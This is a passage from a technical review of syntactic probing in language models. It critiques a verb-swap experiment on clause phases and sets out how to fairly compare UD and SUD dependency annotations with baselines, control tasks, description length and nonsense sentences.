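UD itself therefore predicts that subject and verb should be closer in the finite clause, which is the half of the finding that Chen and Chin consider impossible to explain from UD distances. The other half fits the extra word, as they acknowledge. Let $a$ be the amount that one link adds to the probe distance, and $b$ the amount that one intervening word adds. Compared with the bare clause, the finite clause has one link fewer and the infinitival clause has one word more, so

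$$\beta_{\text{fin}}=-a,\qquad \beta_{\text{inf}}=+b$$

where $\beta$ is the difference from the bare clause. Any positive $a$ and $b$ produce the pattern. Chen and Chin rule out each factor separately but not the two together. The control with *expect* doesn't help, because UD puts *he* and *ate* one link apart there and *him* and *eat* two.

If annotators instead made *him* the subject of *eat* after *see* and *watch*, the bare questions would average between one and two links. Only UD would then predict a shorter distance in finite clauses and a longer one in infinitival clauses.

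The observed differences in distance are well below one full link. This counts somewhat against the UD explanation, but a probe that recovers trees imperfectly also tends to blur the differences between them. Chen and Chin's probes got only 56–67% of undirected links right on ordinary treebank sentences, even at the best layer of each model. Measuring the distance the same probes assign between objects and lower verbs in the treebank's own `xcomp` sentences would show how large a difference to expect.

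SUD's distances for *him* and *eat* also go down for the finite clause and up for the infinitival one. The probes learned from UD, so SUD could affect the results only if the activations themselves were arranged partly as SUD describes. Still, a difference that UD can't explain wouldn't have to come from phases, because a dependency analysis with *to* as a head would also explain it.

### The parser check and the footnote

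Chen and Chin checked their distances with spaCy, an automatic parser. It gave *him* and *eat* the same distance in all three conditions for 98.8% of the question sets, but did so for *what* and *him* in only 79.4%. Chen and Chin say that spaCy's annotation scheme, an older relative of UD, agrees with UD on the links that matter, but the two schemes differ on *expect him to eat*. SpaCy's parses of the test questions are also irrelevant, because the probes learned their distances from the English Web Treebank. The right check would use a parser trained on that treebank.

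An earlier version of the experiment included *convince* and *require*. Chen and Chin removed both because spaCy attached the following noun to the main verb as its object. UD attaches *him* to *expect* in the same way, so removing the two verbs made the questions match spaCy rather than the probes' training trees.

Chen and Chin anticipate part of this objection in a footnote. They grant that on another analysis the pronoun attaches to the main verb, which makes its distance to *eat* larger, but they write that "the design relies only on that distance being invariant across conditions" and that they verified this for each item. They are right that the size of the distance doesn't matter. But in UD the distance is larger in bare and infinitival clauses than in finite ones, so it isn't invariant. Their defence works only for the comparison of bare with infinitival clauses, where the extra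 *to* remains a problem.

Generative grammarians also dispute the attachment, so UD's choice is not eccentric. In *ECM Constructions as Complex Predicates*, Akimenka notes that Chomsky's early analysis of *Mary believes him to like cheese* treated *him* as the object of a complex predicate, *believe-to-like-cheese*.

The result for *what* and *him* holds up better. UD predicts a shorter distance in the finite question, but all 13 models show a longer one. This could be evidence of structure beyond UD, or the probe could be wrongly attaching *what* to the main verb. That mistake would make the distances 2, 2 and 3, which also gives a longer distance in the finite question and little change in the infinitival one. It is a plausible mistake, since the object of a verb usually belongs to the nearest clause and questions like these are rare in ordinary text. Applying Kennedy's filter for wrongly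 parsed word pairs would show how much of the effect depends on such mistakes.

### Swapping the main verb inside the model

Chen and Chin's causal test avoids the extra word. They run a model on one question, such as *What did she expect him to eat?*, and replace the vector for *expect* in an early layer with the vector for *think* from a matching question. They then measure probe distances in later layers. The question still contains *him to eat*, so its length and wording can't explain a change in those distances. They also make the opposite swap and, as a control, swap verbs that take the same kind of complement.

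If *think* introduces the structure of a finite clause, the distance between *what* and *him* should increase and the distance between *him* and *eat* should decrease. The table shows how many models changed as predicted.

| Swap | *what*, *him* | *him*, *eat* |
|---|---|---|
| Finite verb into infinitival question | longer in 11 of 13 | shorter in 10 of 13 |
| Infinitival verb into finite question | shorter in 11 of 13 | longer in 13 of 13 |

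All four shifts appear in eight models. Most are between 0.2 and 0.6, while the largest shift from a control swap ranges from 0.02 to 0.17 across the models. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a borderline case because one of its shifts is only 0.08. For each model, Chen and Chin count the largest significant shift in a band of up to three layers around the layer where the original effect was strongest, but the shifts don't hold throughout the band.

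The experiment shows that the main verb's vector affects how later layers arrange the words of the clause below it. Chen and Chin go further and treat the opposite shifts as evidence for phases, arguing that adding structure could only lengthen distances. But moving a word from one head to another lengthens some distances and shortens others. Moving *him* from the main verb to *eat* shortens its distance to *eat* from two links to one and lengthens its distance to the main verb's other dependents from two links to three. If the probe treats *what* as one of those dependents, changing the head of *him* in an ordinary dependency tree produces all four predicted shifts.

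If the probe correctly attaches *what* to *eat*, inserting *think* should instead shrink both distances, and inserting *expect* should increase them. This happened in Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the five exceptions for which Chen and Chin say they have no principled explanation. But correct attachment doesn't explain all the results either. In the unmodified questions, *what* was also farther from *he* in finite clauses in these two models, which correct attachment doesn't predict. It also doesn't explain why inserting a finite verb increased the distance between *him* and *eat* in Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Comparing the trees that the probes produce before and after each swap would show whether *him* and *what* change heads.

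The swap doesn't isolate syntax from meaning either. A verb's vector encodes both its meaning and the kind of clause it takes. The control swaps stay within groups such as *think*, *believe* and *say*, so they don't control for any difference in meaning between those verbs and *want* or *allow*. Chen and Chin also leave open whether the affected structure influences what the model writes.

### Phase cohesion as an added assumption

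Even with perfectly matched distances, phase theory alone would not predict the result for *him* and *eat*, because it restricts which operations the grammar can perform across a boundary, not how similar vectors are. Chen and Chin therefore add an assumption called phase-internal cohesion, under which words inside the same completed phase have more similar representations. They support it with the role of phases in agreement and case, and with studies of how people read clause boundaries.

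The assumption still doesn't determine the sign for finite clauses. The vP boundary between *he* and *ate* should increase the distance between them, as in the infinitival clause, while the CP that contains both should reduce it. The distance falls below the bare baseline only if the CP's effect is stronger, and the theory doesn't require this. If the CP's effect had been weaker, the difference would have been positive, which would also have been compatible with phases. Chen and Chin therefore present cohesion as one possible account and the signs themselves as their main claim.

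Their data contain a cleaner comparison, which they use only to justify pooling the infinitival verbs. They analyse *him* after *expect* as the subject of the lower clause. They class *want*, *allow* and *need* as control verbs, where *him* belongs to the main clause and controls a silent PRO. The word order is the same for both types, and the UD trees differ only in the label on *him*. This comparison parallels Kennedy's, but with objects instead of subjects.

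The generative analyses put *him* in different clauses after *expect* and after the control verbs, but the probes show no consistent difference. Averaged over the 13 models, the distance between *him* and *eat* exceeds that in the bare question by 0.17 after *expect* and by 0.18 after the control verbs. The increase is larger after the control verbs in six models and after *expect* in five. The test is weak because it compares one verb with three, and linguists could dispute the classification of *want*. Still, the probes do not separate the two generative analyses on the contrast in these data where the dependency distances actually match.

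## What a fair comparison requires

Most comparisons so far have changed more than the syntactic analysis. Tenney and colleagues' scores for constituents and dependencies, for example, come from different corpora. A fair comparison changes only the trees. Researchers also have to check whether the result came from a property of the trees other than their grammar, such as their height.

### The same words and comparable labels

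UD and SUD annotations can easily cover the same text. For comparing constituency trees with dependency trees, the bibliography of *The Grammar of Transformers* lists *Parallel Trees* (2025), a newer alternative to the Penn Treebank that aligns the two formalisms.

Both annotations must also divide the text into the same words. If one scheme splits a particle from its noun and the other doesn't, the number of links, the distances and the baseline all differ. Language models also split rare words into pieces, so a researcher has to combine the pieces into one vector per word, for instance by averaging them, and use the same rule for both schemes.

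Labels complicate the comparison. Tuora and colleagues found that SUD's lead in parsing tended to be larger where it simplified the labels more. The easiest remedy is to score only the heads. A study that needs labels should merge them until each UD label has exactly one SUD counterpart.

### A floor and a ceiling for each scheme

Joining neighbouring words tends to get more links right under SUD than under UD. Each scheme therefore needs its own floor, the score that a method with no knowledge of grammar achieves, and its own ceiling, such as the score of a strong parser. A probe's score can then go on a scale from one to the other:

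$$r=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a probe scores 70 for UD and 68 for SUD, with floors of 45 and 50 and a ceiling of 90 for both. The probe covers 56% of the range from floor to ceiling for UD and 45% for SUD, so UD's two-point lead becomes an 11-point lead.

Different baselines rule out different explanations of a probe's score. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* uses two that ignore the words. One links each word to the next. The other counts, for each sentence length, how often the treebank links each pair of positions, and builds a tree from the most frequent links. The second baseline can score high because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding direction and UD's 36 labels raises the number to more than a billion, which is a good reason to prefer directed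 scores.

Word vectors without context show how much a probe can predict from the words alone, and an untrained network adds context without any learning. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the influence of individual words by subtracting each word's input vector from its vector at every later layer before training the probe.

### Control tasks

A probe might also score well because it has memorised the vocabulary. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a task that has no linguistic content. They give each word $v$ in the vocabulary a random behaviour $C(v)$, which it keeps wherever it occurs:

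$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T)=f\big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the words of a sentence and $f$ turns their behaviours into outputs. For parts of speech, the behaviour is a random tag, so *dog* might be an adverb throughout. For dependency heads, it is one of three instructions: attach to yourself, to the first word or to the last word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

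$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

They tested probes on ELMo's first contextual layer. The bilinear probe in the table scores each candidate head for a word by combining the two words' vectors through a matrix.

| Task | Probe | Linguistic accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
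| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Head | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The paper's text gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe, but its table lists that figure for a version trained with dropout, a method of preventing overfitting. Either way, adding the hidden layer raises accuracy by about three points and eliminates selectivity.

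Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a model really encodes a property.

For UD against SUD, however, selectivity adds nothing to the ranking. Both schemes ask for the position of each word's head, so the same control task serves both, and its accuracy cancels:

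$$(A_{\mathrm{UD}}-A_{\text{control}})-(A_{\mathrm{SUD}}-A_{\text{control}})=A_{\mathrm{UD}}-A_{\mathrm{SUD}}$$

Control tasks can still help in choosing a probe that memorises little before the comparison. They don't suit the structural probe, because they can attach a word to itself, which leaves it with no path to the other words and so no tree distance from them.

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the high control score is that a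 model's vectors identify the word, which is all a probe needs to predict its random tag.

A control is more informative if it keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for non-syntactic probes, where the shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. For UD and SUD, the suspected shortcut is tree shape.

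### Trees of the same shape

UD's lead grows with the extra height of SUD trees, but the grammatical difference between the two analyses grows with it too. One way to separate the two effects is to select sentences whose UD and SUD trees differ but have the same height. In *The dog has barked*, UD links the words in the order *The*–*dog*–*barked*–*has*, and SUD links them in the order *The*–*dog*–*has*–*barked*. Both trees have height 2 and contain the same six distances between words, with *has* and *barked* swapped.

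Sentences like this mostly test auxiliaries and copulas, because a preposition that becomes a head adds a link to its own branch. The probe should also learn from matched sentences. Kulmizev and colleagues' SUD probe did worse even on determiners, where the schemes agree, which suggests that a poor fit to some links affects the others.

The other way is to build new trees. If a word without dependents exchanges places with its head, the tree keeps its shape exactly. The lower word takes over all the head's links, and the old head becomes a leaf. Doing this to the auxiliary and the preposition in the running example gives function words as heads without any extra height:

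```
UD                        UD's shape, function heads

chased                    has
├── dog                   ├── dog
│   └── The               │   └── The
├── has                   ├── chased
├── cat                   ├── cat
│   └── the               │   └── the
└── room                  └── from
    ├── from                  ├── room
    └── the                   └── the
```

The tree on the right has some grammatical basis. De Marneffe and colleagues consider the noun only the formal head of *from the room*, and this tree gives that role to the preposition. If UD scores higher than SUD because its trees are flat, it should not score higher than this scheme.

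Researchers can isolate the effect of tree shape with an invented scheme that has no linguistic motive. For each frequent word, a coin toss decides whether the word swaps places with its head whenever it is a leaf. If several leaves of one head qualify, only the leftmost moves. *The* might then govern its noun while *a* doesn't, which no linguist has proposed. The rule is random but consistent, like Hewitt and Liang's control, so a probe can learn it.

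The coin toss produces a flat invented analysis from UD trees and a tall one from SUD trees. If the same share of words moves in both, a gap between their probe scores is evidence that tree shape matters. UD trees have more leaves, so the coin may have to be biased for UD to keep the shares equal. The exchanges also change the lengths of links, so each invented analysis needs its own baseline.

### More than one type of probe

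Height may be a problem for one probe and not for another. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained two probes on multilingual BERT's last layer with UD trees in nine languages. Both learn the same matrix $B$ and the same distance $d_B$. One is the structural probe. The other, a simple parser called a structured perceptron, minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t}d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'}d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

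where $t$ is the treebank's tree and $t'$ ranges over all trees that connect the words. The loss is zero as soon as no other tree has a smaller total distance.

In *Dogs have slept*, UD links *Dogs*–*slept* and *have*–*slept*. Suppose a probe predicts a distance of 1.4 for *Dogs*–*slept*, 1 for *have*–*slept* and 1.5 for *Dogs*–*have*. UD's tree has the smallest total distance, 2.4, so the parser's loss is zero. The structural probe's targets for the three pairs are 1, 1 and 2, so its errors still add up to 0.9.

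The parser scored higher than the structural probe on UUAS in most languages, but the probe scored higher in all nine on the other metric, the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances over all pairs of words. When the researchers turned each prediction into a tree and measured distances in that tree before computing the correlation, the average difference shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

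Each probe did best on the metric closest to its training objective. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS because researchers understand it better. The rank correlation is also hard to compare across schemes, because flat trees contain many equal distances, while the distances in tall trees are more spread out. The parser doesn't have to reproduce long distances, so SUD's taller trees should affect it less. Running it on both schemes would be an easy way to test this.

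The head-word probe of Agarwal and colleagues also avoids depth targets, but it is still partly affected by tree height. It chooses each word's head by distance, which is the same in both directions. If it picks the nearest word, *from* must be nearer to its head than to its dependent *room*. The same holds along the whole branch, so the distances must grow at each step from root to leaf, and a taller tree has more steps. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe doesn't have this constraint, because its matrix can score *from* as the head of *room* differently from *room* as the head of *from*.

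### Description length

Accuracy doesn't show how much effort a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure quality and effort together in bits. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as short a message as possible. They can send a few labels, each train the same probe on them, use the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, and repeat. The total length is

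$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $x$ are the activations, $y$ the labels, $K$ the number of possible labels and $p_{\theta_i}$ the predictions of a probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. The $S$ cut-off points $t_1,\dots,t_S$ grow from 0.1% to 100% of the data. A probe that learns quickly gives a shorter message than one that learns slowly, even if both reach the same final accuracy.

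A second version sends the probe itself along with the labels:

$$L_{\text{var}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i}\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The first term is the code length of the probe's weights, measured by how far their learned distribution $\beta$ departs from a distribution $\alpha$ that both people agreed on beforehand. The second is the code length of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$.

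Voita and Titov tested both versions of description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored 96.3% on the control task and 93.7% on real parts of speech, but the control task needed a longer online code, 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe settings, the control task had the higher accuracy in eight and the shorter description length in none. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers also changed with the random seed, while the ranking by description length didn't.

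They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the lowest layer are random. These are their results for the first contextual layer:

| Task | Accuracy, trained and random | Online code in kilobits, trained and random | Reduction through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent labels | 86.4, 77.6 | 570, 1,081 | 47% |
| Dependency labels | 94.0, 90.3 | 74, 106 | 30% |

Training shortens the code more for constituents, but this is not a fair comparison of formalisms. The constituent task has nine times as many training examples, so the extra code length needed for learning is spread over more labels.

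The number of labels also matters. Voita and Titov report compression relative to a code that treats all labels as equally likely, which uses $\log_2K$ bits per label for $K$ labels. That is 5.17 bits for UD's 36 labels and 4.64 for SUD's 25. If a probe needed 0.5 bits per word under both schemes, UD would appear to compress better, with a ratio of 10.3 compared with 9.3 for SUD.

Predicting heads avoids this problem. Each word in a nine-word sentence has nine possible heads under either scheme, the root or one of the eight other words. The two codes describe almost the same facts, so their lengths in bits are directly comparable, unlike attachment scores. Since a short program converts one tree into the other, an ideal code would be nearly as short for SUD as for UD. A large gap between the measured code lengths would therefore mean that one scheme suits this family of probes better.

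### Words without meaning

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on Jabberwocky sentences. They made the test sentences by replacing many of the words in an English UD treebank with pronounceable nonsense, as in *I povicated your briticists very much*.

The parser-like probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. It still scored 20.4 points higher on BERT than on word vectors with positions but no context. On the structural probe's rank correlation, BERT's lead over the most-frequent-links baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by joining neighbouring words. The probes may account for part of the drop, since they were not trained on such words.

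*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) replaces words in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian sentences with other real words, producing nonsensical combinations. Each replacement must have occurred elsewhere with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. Annotators judged 73% of the German sentences grammatical, 78% of the English and 87% of the French. For an earlier method that ignores dependencies, the figures were 10%, 36% and 0%, although the samples were small. On sentences from the newer method, a directed and labelled probe kept most of its performance. Its performance fell more with left-to-right models than with masked ones, and more on finding heads than on naming relations.

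A comparison of rival schemes should measure how much more probe performance drops under one scheme than the other on nonsense sentences. Both methods of making these sentences keep most function words and replace the content words that UD links directly, so UD's lead should shrink if it came from meaning. This check is especially important for current models because left-to-right models lose more performance on nonsense sentences.

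### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Even if one scheme clearly outscores its rivals, the result might have little to do with how the model handles grammar. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant relation between probe scores and grammatical ability across 32 models. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*.

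Neither probe's scores were significantly related to the overall BLiMP score (p = 0.117 for the structural probe and 0.998 for the head-word probe). Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of reflexives like *themselves* had a significant relation with the probe scores. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because the scores of a probe trained on similarity of word meaning, with no syntax in its target, predicted how well models handle irregular word forms.

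They also looked at individual links in four difficult test sets. In three of them, for most models, finding the relevant link coincided with passing the item in only 40–60% of cases.

With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. The structural probe's correlation was about 0.28, so a moderate relation remains possible. The same study could also turn out differently with SUD trees. In *The dogs have barked*, *dogs* agrees with *have*, and SUD links these two words while UD doesn't.

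A better-fitting analysis may therefore not describe what the model uses. To test whether it does, researchers need to change the model's activations and observe the output. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy did this using directions that a probe had found. The changes sometimes altered the output in predictable ways, but not reliably across models or probes.

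### Languages as the unit of evidence

A claim about language models in general needs evidence from many languages, which the field rarely provides. *The Grammar of Transformers* covers 337 articles on syntax in transformer models, up to July 2025. Of these, 69% test only English and 91% include it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% including its variants. Among 147 studies that use probing, 85% report finding syntactic information, although publication bias may have raised that share.

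The review puts dependency parsing and constituency in one category and doesn't classify studies by annotation scheme, so it can't show how often researchers probe for UD, SUD or phrases.

In a multilingual study, each language should count once. If $D_\ell$ is UD's lead in language $\ell$, the uncertainty of the average lead over $n$ languages depends on how much $D_\ell$ varies between them:

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

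where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the leads. Suppose UD leads by 1.5 points on average in 20 languages, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 3.4, so the languages don't settle which scheme is ahead. Someone who instead treated 20,000 test sentences as independent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would get an interval from 1.2 to 1.8 and announce a clear result. Closely related languages aren't independent either, so the sample should cover many families.

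### A protocol for UD and SUD

The following experiment would meet these requirements for one current model.

1. Choose a left-to-right model with public weights, since a probe needs the activations, and make an untrained copy.
2. Collect 20 treebanks from as many language families as possible and cut them to the same size. Include some that annotators drew in SUD, and convert those to UD. Where possible, test on text published after the model's training, because the model may have read the older treebanks.
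3. Prepare five sets of trees for the same words: UD, SUD, function heads in UD's shape, and the flat and tall coin-toss schemes.
4. Train the structural probe, the parser-like probe and a bilinear probe on each set, with several random starts. Choose the best layer for each on development data.
5. Report heads only, with a floor and a ceiling for each scheme, and the online description length for the bilinear probe. Break the scores down by relation, as Vigneaux and colleagues do, because an average can hide a change in a few constructions.
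6. Repeat the test on nonsense sentences, and calculate the uncertainty over languages.

A comparison that uses a left-to-right model may favor SUD for reasons unrelated to grammar. Such a model computes the vector for *has* before it processes the next word, so the vector is the same in *The dog has fleas* and *The dog has chased the cat*. SUD makes *has* the root of both sentences, while UD makes it the root of only the first. Scoring *will*, which is nearly always an auxiliary, separately from *has* would show how large the effect is.

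The table gives invented results for three pure cases. Each figure is a lead in points of UAS.

| Lead (invented figures) | Flat trees suit the probe | The model arranges words as UD does | Meaning gives UD's heads away |
|---|---|---|---|
| UD over SUD, structural probe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| UD over SUD, bilinear probe | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| UD over function heads in UD's shape, structural probe | 0 | 4 | 4 |
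| Flat over tall coin-toss scheme, structural probe | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| UD over SUD, word vectors without context | 0–4 | 0 | 4 |
| UD over SUD, structural probe, nonsense sentences | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The usual published comparison, in the first row, can't distinguish the three cases. Real results would probably be a mixture of them. If UD scored 4 points above SUD but only 1 point above function heads in UD's own shape, most of the lead would come from shape. If SUD scored higher with the bilinear probe and had the shorter description length, the published preference for UD would be specific to the structural probe.

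If the results match the middle column, the remaining step is to measure how often the model still chooses the right verb form after directions are removed from its activations. One run removes the directions that only the UD probe uses, and another removes an equal number that only the SUD probe uses. If accuracy drops more without the UD directions, UD describes something that the model relies on. If it drops more without the SUD directions, the model relies more on SUD's structure, even though the probe recovered it less well.
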